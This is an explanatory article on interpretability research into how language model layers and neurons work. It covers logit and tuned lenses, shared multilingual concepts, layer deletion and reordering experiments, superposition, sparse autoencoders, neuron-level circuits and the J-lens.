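|---|---|---|
| First layers | Assemble tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Up to about halfway | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the prediction |
| Second half | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the readout approaches the final prediction |
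| Last layers | Remove unwanted candidates and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The first stage is needed because a token is often only part of a word. In one Pythia model, Lad and colleagues found an early-layer attention component that carried information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token. Later layers can then treat the word as a unit.

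The evidence for the second stage is less direct. Much of it comes from other researchers' probing and patching experiments. The evidence for a lack of progress towards a prediction comes from the logit lens, which can miss a prediction in an unfamiliar format. The tuned lens showed error falling in early layers too. The last stage doesn't always sharpen the prediction, since some Pythia models became less certain in their final layers.

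Lad and colleagues also used the effects of skipping or swapping layers as evidence for their stages, which they describe as averages over many tokens, with fuzzy boundaries and some overlap. Belrose and colleagues found that, in their largest Pythia model, questions that took longer to learn during training also tended to need more layers before the top answer stopped changing. The same layer may therefore be refining the answer to one question while still working out the answer to another.

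### A middle shared between languages

Multilingual models make it possible to separate what a text means from the words that express it. Wendler and colleagues chose Llama 2 because about 90% of its training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese. They had it translate a word, repeat a word and fill in a missing word. Each prompt had one obvious answer, and the researchers used the logit lens to track the probability of that answer and of its English equivalent.

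The version with 70 billion weights has 80 layers. When it translated into Chinese, it went through three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, the readout was close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and neither the Chinese answer nor the English one stood out.
- In layers 41 to 70, the readout was confident and the English word led.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The pattern was similar for German, French and Russian, and in the two smaller versions of the model. English had a smaller lead in the repetition task, and no early lead when that task was in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this may be because every Chinese answer had a single token, while many of the German, French and Russian answers needed several.

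Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because of the training data. The flower example is a simplified version of this idea. They argue against the view that the model translates everything into English and back, using a measure called token energy, which is how closely the representation lies along the output vectors. It stayed at around 20% of the level for a typical output vector until layer 70, then rose to about 30%. So even when the lens confidently showed an English word, most of the representation lay in directions that barely affected the next-token scores.

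A readout can't establish that the model uses these shared concepts. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* by patching activations from one prompt into another. They found evidence for concept representations that don't depend on language.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, carried out more specific interventions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second model that replaces the original's neurons with a larger set of "features", few of which are active at once. Many respond to something a person can name. The researchers then traced how the features affected one another and the output.

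Some features represented smallness or the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while others tracked the language of the prompt. If these are separate parts of the computation, changing one should leave the others intact. The researchers tried three swaps:

1. They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small", in the language of each prompt.
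2. They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
3. They replaced the features that identified the prompt's language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

Features taken from English worked in French and Chinese without changing the output language, which is strong evidence that the model uses shared representations. The first swap needed an unnaturally strong intervention, at six times the synonym features' normal strength. But the answer changed at a fairly consistent strength in all three languages, about four times normal, as we would expect if they relied on the same mechanism.

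The sharing was only partial. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. English also had some priority. The features for producing a word meaning "large" often had stronger direct links to the English words, and Lindsey and colleagues call English the default output. They caution that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

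"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how many features a model shares between languages by comparing the features active in paragraphs and in their translations. It divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 300 features and they share 100, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. The overlap between translations, relative to that between unrelated paragraphs, was greatest in the middle layers, while the layers near the beginning and end were highly language-specific. According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

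The overlap also grows through a text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025), which reports preliminary results, compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs and found that the last sentences tended to share more features than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences tended to share fewer, so the increase doesn't simply come from more features being active. A sentence near the end has more context before it, which may let the model represent its meaning more fully. A layer's representation thus depends on position in the text as well as on depth.

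*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a separate study from November 2025, also reports shared representations, and it changed the output language by editing a few features in late layers. Lindsey and colleagues had changed it by editing near the start of the network. Both results make sense if early layers detect the language and late layers use that information to choose the word.

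Some middle-layer features respond to the same concept across formats as well as languages. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature that responds to prose about eyes in several languages, to the eyes in faces made of typed characters, and to the code for eyes in a drawing. An "@" activated the feature only when it appeared within enough of a typed face. Suppressing a feature for "smile" while the model wrote drawing code turned a smiling face into a frowning one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these results are also preliminary.

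### Where representations are most useful

If the middle layers represent meaning and the last ones prepare the next token, the middle layers should be more useful for tasks that depend on a text's meaning. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* by using each layer's output in turn to represent texts in 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking them by relevance. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which processes text without attention.

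In nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. Picking the best of many layers may account for part of this advantage, but it doesn't explain why the best layers tended to be near the middle.

Skean and colleagues link the result to compression. They measured how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread through the representation space:

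S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along direction i. S is 0 if all the tokens lie along one direction, and ln 8, or about 2.1, if their squared length is spread equally over eight. In Pythia, this entropy dipped in the middle layers, and more deeply in larger models. The dip is consistent with the peak in dimension that Cheng and colleagues found, because they compared different passages, while S compares tokens within a single passage.

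The middle layers' advantage seems to depend more on training a model to predict the next piece of its input than on whether the input is text or images. Skean and colleagues found that four vision transformers improved all the way to their final layers. The exception was AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text. Its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The iGPT models, which predict pixels, also grouped images best partway through. Compression can't be the whole explanation, though, because BERT's middle layers also beat its last one, even though BERT sees the whole text at once and showed little compression.

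### Steady progress or a path through abstraction

The tuned lens recovers the final prediction better from each successive layer, and this smooth improvement is the best evidence that a language model progresses steadily towards its output. But the tuned lens converts each layer's format before reading it, so it measures how much a layer reveals about the prediction, not how closely the layer resembles the output. Later layers can reveal more about the next word while their format stays far from the one that produces it.

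The multilingual results better fit a path through abstraction, in which the model first builds a representation of the content, then selects the part it needs for the next token and expresses it in the right language. If French input simply became more like Chinese output at every layer, we wouldn't expect an English word to rank highest for 30 layers, or French and Chinese texts to share the most features in the middle layers. We also wouldn't expect the last layers to become less useful for judging what a text is about.

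This partly supports Trim's picture of early layers as close to the input and late layers as close to the output. But Trim expected the middle layers to be the hardest to interpret, and in Claude some of their features, such as "opposite", are among the easiest to name, because people have words for concepts that are neither particular inputs nor particular outputs.

Predictions read from a model's later layers can be less accurate than those read from earlier ones. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The predictions they read with the tuned lens were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer.

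## Whether the layers are ordered steps

Even if each layer makes the prediction easier to read, the layers needn't depend on one another. In a network with residual connections, two neighbouring layers might make nearly independent additions to the same running sum.

### The paths through two blocks

Take a network with two residual blocks, f₁ and f₂. For an input x, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

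We can split the last term into what f₂ would have added without f₁ and the difference that f₁ makes:

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + [f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)]

The four terms correspond to four paths. The input can skip both blocks, go through either one alone, or go through both in turn. Only the term in square brackets depends on the order of the blocks. If we swap them, it becomes f₁(x + f₂(x)) − f₁(x).

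This interaction term can be negligible. If f₂ is linear and each block's output is a tenth the size of its input, the term is a hundredth the size of x. But the term can also contain the whole answer. Suppose x represents the song "Imagine", f₁ adds a song's performer and f₂ adds a person's spouse. A song has no spouse, so f₂(x) is zero and Yoko Ono appears only in the interaction term. If the blocks are swapped, f₂ runs before f₁ has added a person, so the output includes John Lennon but not Yoko Ono.

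Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, extended this expansion to n blocks, which give 2ⁿ paths. They deleted blocks from trained image classifiers. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, reduced it to guessing. Deleting one block from a 54-block ResNet made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting ten blocks leaves one path in 1,024, but the error was only about 20%. An intact network of this type has an error of 6.4%, according to *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016). When Veit and colleagues shuffled the blocks, the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

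They concluded that the network behaves like a collection of shallower networks. Over 95% of its paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, and the training signal shrinks rapidly as paths get longer, so paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed little to training. *Multi-Residual Networks* supports this with a 14-layer network that ran ten functions side by side in each block. It had as many weights as a 110-layer ResNet and nearly the same error. An 8-layer version did about one percentage point worse, so the task needed some depth.

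### Deleting and reordering layers in language models

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deeper models were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. We would expect this if the interaction term is small, because a swap changes only that term, while a deletion also removes the layer's own update.

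The first and last layers behaved differently. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the model's predictions, and Belrose and colleagues had also found that only the first layer was crucial. Swapping the last two layers did as much damage in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly unchanged. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy, and because each of its layers has fewer weights.

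Swapping two neighbouring layers moves each by only one place. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested larger changes to Llama 2 and BERT, including reversing the middle layers, shuffling them, and running them all on the same input and averaging the results. Performance declined gradually under each change. Random orders did better than the reverse order, so the original order still mattered somewhat. Running the layers in parallel hurt performance much more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on the other benchmarks.

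Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. Their method was to:

1. choose how many consecutive layers to remove
2. find the block of that length whose input and output point in the most similar directions
3. delete the block and connect the layers on either side
4. train the shortened model briefly to repair the join

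Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed until about 20% of the layers were gone in Qwen models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45% to 55% in Llama 2 models. It then fell sharply to chance. After the repair, removing the deepest layers except the last one worked almost as well.

Those layers still contributed to the model's output. The error in predicting ordinary text grew steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed more of them. Scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, began to fall as soon as they removed any. A model gets a multiple-choice question right as long as it ranks the correct option above the other three, so its score can hold steady even after a good deal of damage.

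### Building on earlier results or adjusting the prediction

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the dependence between layers more directly. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's update changed. If u is a later layer's normal update and ū is its update after the skip, the measure is

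change = ‖u − ū‖ / ‖u‖

With two blocks, this is the size of the interaction term relative to the second block's whole update.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' updates much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much for the final prediction, so they seem to do important work mostly independently of one another. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only for the earlier tokens in a text. Skipping second-half layers this way had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They concluded that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the next token.

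If a model solved a hard problem by building on intermediate results, we would expect it to rely more on its later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by that layer's effect on later computation. The average didn't increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required. They also fitted linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. But a linear fit gives more weight to the directions that vary most, so it could miss a new computation that takes up little of the representation.

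*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, but called for more robust measures. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task and reached a partly different conclusion. Their prompts described a chain of two to ten family relations and ended just before a one-word answer. For example, a prompt might say that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, leaving the model to supply "daughter" as Elizabeth's relation to Michael.

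In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also performed poorly on the task. The evidence was clearer after training on the task. Csordás and colleagues had averaged their depth measure over all the tokens of an answer, which might hide an effect confined to one token. They also found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps. A transformer can therefore learn to use depth this way, but ordinary training on text seems to encourage it only weakly.

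### Equal progress without dependence

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report that every layer contributes about equally, which seems to contradict the finding that the second half contributes less. They give each token its index in the vocabulary, fit a linear regression that predicts the next token's index from a layer's representation, and compute the share of the variation that the regression fails to explain:

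PR = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is the actual index, x̂ the predicted one and x̄ the average. This prediction residual falls by roughly the same factor ρ at every layer:

PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) PR₁

The formula has the same form as He and Su's earlier law of data separation. The pattern held in GPT, Llama and Mistral models, and also in Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. The correlation between layer number and the logarithm of PR had an absolute value of at least 0.98. The pattern was absent at the start of training. It was noisy in BERT, even when He and Su tested the model on predicting hidden words, the task it was trained on. It was also absent in T5, which has separate networks for reading and writing text.

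The steps can be very small. In GPT-1, ρ was about 0.993, so PR fell by about 7% over 12 layers. PR is also an odd measure, because it treats token 500 as close to token 501 even if the two are unrelated. Many vocabularies give common tokens low numbers, so PR may partly track how common the next token is.

The two studies measure different things. PR measures how well a single direction in the representation predicts the next token's index. It would fall evenly whether each layer made its own independent correction or needed the previous layer's result. Skipping a layer distinguishes these cases. A late layer can also change the residual stream very little overall but still move it along the one direction PR uses. Layers can therefore contribute equally to PR even if the later ones depend only weakly on each other.

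*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) suggests why many small steps might help without forming a chain. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the first and last layers turned the representation by nearly 90 degrees. Each middle layer turned it by about 26 degrees for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models the middle layers took smaller steps, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

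Updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly related, whereas on a smooth path they should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues think most middle layers act like an ensemble, a group of models whose separate errors partly cancel when averaged. If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/ℓ. Across about 200 training results, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell at roughly this rate, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3.

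This supports half of Trim's hypothesis about equal steps along a continuous path. The middle steps are roughly equal in size but don't follow a smooth path. The ensemble explanation is less certain than the measurements because it relies partly on a comparison with much simpler networks without attention.

### Recall that finishes too late

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied prompts where the order should matter, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed prompts that a model could answer from only part of the text. To find out when each name became available, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a representation into a second prompt and has the model describe what the representation contains.

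When LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered questions such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is, the performer's name first appeared at the word "Imagine" at layer 9 of 32 on average, and the spouse's name first appeared at the last word at about layer 14. When the model knew both facts separately but failed the combined question, these averages were about 12 and 17. If the first step happens late, too few layers may remain for the second, or the remaining layers may not store the necessary fact.

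To test this, Biran and colleagues copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which gave it another chance to use the earlier layers. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. Still, the model's weights hadn't changed, so many of the failures came from which information reached which layer, not from missing knowledge.

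The order is less neat for questions that take more steps. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. In four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could decode the final answer at the last word from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate name at the subject only from layer 5.6. They didn't find this reversal in two-step questions.

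They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them. An early answer may therefore be a plausible candidate that later layers confirm. The order in which names become readable doesn't by itself show which computations depend on which others.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) proposes that, for tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt, depth helps only when the result of one layer's search changes what the next layer searches for. Patching experiments on the paper's trained transformers found this kind of dependence.

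### Running the same layers again

A looped, or depth-recurrent, model runs the same group of layers several times, so a fact stored in those layers is available on every pass. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained such models from scratch to combine stored facts. With more loops, the models could answer questions that needed more steps than any in their training, though too many loops made the answers worse. Ordinary transformers struggled with these longer questions.

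Another pass through the layers helps only if it can use the previous pass's result. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that the intermediate name in a two-step question was often readable after the first pass, but in a format that the second pass couldn't use well. Inserting the name's ordinary input vector nearly closed the performance gap between familiar and new combinations of facts, without further training.

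Other loops settle into repetition. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In three of the models, the representation after each layer soon became almost the same on every pass, although it still differed from layer to layer. In the fourth, Ouro, the representations kept drifting. Within each loop, the layers often went through stages like those of an ordinary model's full depth. Once a model is repeating the same cycle, extra passes can't add new reasoning steps, but its layers still do different work in a regular order.

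### Which sense of "successive" survives

The layers are successive in that the network runs them in order, the prediction generally becomes easier to read in later layers, and the first, middle and last layers do different kinds of work. However, most middle layers don't need exactly what the layer before them produced. In some computations, a later step does depend on an earlier result, such as finding a performer before finding the performer's spouse, and these computations can fail when the first result arrives too late. Under the mapping account, we can therefore describe depth as a broad progression, but we can't assume that every intermediate space is a necessary step towards the next.

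## The account in terms of neurons

If most middle layers add nearly independent updates to a running sum, we can try to explain each update separately. The neuron-level account goes further and divides each update into one contribution per neuron.

### A layer as a sum

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP computes a long hidden list of numbers, and each number in that list is the activation of one neuron. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), following earlier work by Geva and colleagues, writes the whole MLP as a sum over these neurons. Leaving out constants:

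aᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)
y = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here x is the MLP's input at one token, σ is the activation function and y is the update that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The vector kᵢ determines what neuron i responds to, and vᵢ determines what it adds. Both vectors are fixed after training, so the input changes only how much of vᵢ the neuron adds.

Suppose x is (2, 1) and the MLP has three ReLU neurons:

| Neuron | k | Activation | v | Contribution |
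|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (1, −3) | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |

The update is (2, 1). The sum is exact and describes the same calculation as the patchwork of flat regions, where the list of active neurons identifies the region.

Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product:

aᵢ = SiLU(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ)

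SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When x · gᵢ is well below zero, the gate is nearly closed and the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add a vector in the direction of vᵢ or in the opposite direction. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles and often describe each one separately.

### Circuits, and a neuron for cats and cars

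In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues argued that the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, were mostly understandable, and that the weights between them formed circuits. A circuit is a small set of neurons, or directions, and the weights that connect them.

One of their circuits recognises dogs' heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons add the two together and respond to a head facing either way. The weights into the "head with neck" neurons make them respond to a head only on the correct side of the neck, so the network does more than look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

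An account in terms of neurons can be tested by experiment, because it predicts what will happen if someone edits the weights. Olah and colleagues tested their explanation of neurons that detect curves at particular angles by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the result closely mimicked the original neurons. A linear probe could show that curves are readable at that layer, but not how the network computes them.

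Other neurons seemed to have no single explanation. Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues adjusted images to activate it as strongly as possible and got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that it wasn't responding to anything the three had in common.

Such polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

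A car circuit suggested why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread this car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and proposed that it let the network represent more concepts than it had neurons.

### Five concepts in two neurons

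Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts. We can reproduce the idea by placing the concepts at equal angles around a circle, 72 degrees apart:

- cat: (1, 0)
- lorry: (0.31, 0.95)
- rose: (−0.81, 0.59)
- salmon: (−0.81, −0.59)
- violin: (0.31, −0.95)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's coordinates and adds the results.

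| Input | Activations | Cat | Lorry | Rose | Salmon | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A cat and a rose | (0.19, 0.59) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the later layer correctly detects the cat in the first row. In the second row, it misses the cat and the rose and wrongly detects a lorry. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Larger layers can represent more concepts this way because, although a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, Olah and colleagues point out that it has exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

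If real networks did this, single neurons would be nearly impossible to interpret. The first neuron here responds to cats, lorries and violins, but that grouping is arbitrary, because any other order around the circle would have worked just as well.

However, a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Suppose two neurons represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "lorry" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are only as many concepts as neurons, and the concepts don't interfere with each other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

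### Replacing the neurons

If concepts are directions that overlap in the neurons, a researcher might recover the directions and study those instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. Given a representation x, it computes a long list of feature activations f and uses them to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)
x̂ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, and there may be many times more directions than numbers in x. Training penalises both the difference between x and x̂ and having many features active at once. With enough examples from the two-neuron network, an SAE could learn the five directions and activate the "cat" feature for an input of (1, 0).

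*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network from "Zoom In". The SAEs revealed curve detectors that people had missed, which filled gaps in the known set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

But confidence in the method had fallen by 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. SAEs also rebuild representations imperfectly, so an explanation based on them leaves out part of the computation. Heap and colleagues found that automated tests can also give good scores to SAE features from a random network. When representations lie on a curved surface, an SAE may need many separate directions to cover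 it.

### Circuits without a second model

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between SAEs and neurons used the wrong numbers, because they treated each entry of the MLP's output y as a neuron. Each entry of y mixes contributions from the whole layer, whereas the activation function acts on each aᵢ separately. There is therefore much more reason for training to align useful distinctions with the activations than with the entries of y.

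They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the score m is the difference between the two logits. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept those at the top and set the rest to their average activations. The kept neurons form the circuit C, and its faithfulness is

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

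where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron at its average. If the whole model scores 5, the fully ablated one scores 1 and the circuit alone scores 4.8, then F is 0.95. They also did the reverse, ablating only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. The remaining gap came from the method used to estimate each neuron's effect. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs a single backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests, in a model with more than 450,000 MLP neurons at each token.

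Subject-verb agreement is a simple choice between two words, and the sentences followed templates. In a second task, which required more reasoning, the model was given a city and had to name the capital of its state. Lindsey and colleagues had studied this task with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

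These results show that a few neurons can control a particular behaviour, but not that a person could say what each neuron does on other texts.

### One main job

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In" who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made that stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that the famous cases of superposition were misread and that most neurons in modern models do one understandable thing.

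The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train activate it too. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

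This contradicts the account of the neuron in "Zoom In". The new explanation is better in that it covers pool tables and bullet trains, which "cats and cars" does not, but it is less obvious how it covers the furry legs.

Cammarata also rejects the superposition interpretation of the car circuit. If the network had stored a car signal across its dog neurons, some later neuron should combine them to recover the signal. Cammarata found no such neuron and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

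A retrained InceptionV1 provides further evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret in a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, but the smaller versions instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car.

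For the groupings that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how far into a neuron's weaker activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

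The 90% is also hard to compare with earlier results. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The 1.7% is easier to compare with this 70% than with the 90%, because the model is the same, but the tools and the standard of judgement both changed. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about the supposed jump from 1.7% to 90%.

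### Predicting when a neuron fires

A description is more convincing if someone else can use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

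Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero at each token raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Accurate descriptions of the strong activations should therefore cover most of what the neurons contribute.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

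AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used a description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired after ablating the neuron.
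- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and got stronger responses than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because a vague topic such as "American states" would often be enough to tell a Colorado passage from a random one. The 73% figure is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures the neuron's effect on the model. But it applies only to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

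### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at the output vector vᵢ. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In both, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

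To read output vectors, they used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced earlier that year. Like the logit lens, it turns a list of numbers from the middle of the model into scores for words. But it first estimates what the later layers will do with that list. The formula, as given in *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, is

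J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l
JLens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J_l h))

The table J_l records how much, on average, each number in the final residual stream changes after a small change to each number at layer l. The average is over many prompts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. U contains the output vectors of the vocabulary, and norm is the model's final rescaling.

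The earlier flower example shows the difference. The output vectors were (2, −1, 0) for "flower", (1, 2, 0) for 花 and (−2, −1, 0) for "snow", and the third number indicated that the answer should be in Chinese. Suppose a neuron adds (0, 0, 1). The logit lens gives all three words a score of 0, as if the neuron did nothing. Suppose also that later layers on average turn each unit of the third number into two-thirds of a unit of the second. Ignoring the rescaling, the J-lens then gives 花 a score of 1.33 and the other words −0.67, which makes the probability of 花 79%.

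The tuned lens learns its table for each layer by training, whereas the J-lens gets its table from the model's responses to small changes. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the J-lens can reveal intermediate concepts that the model uses in reasoning but that do not appear in its answer.

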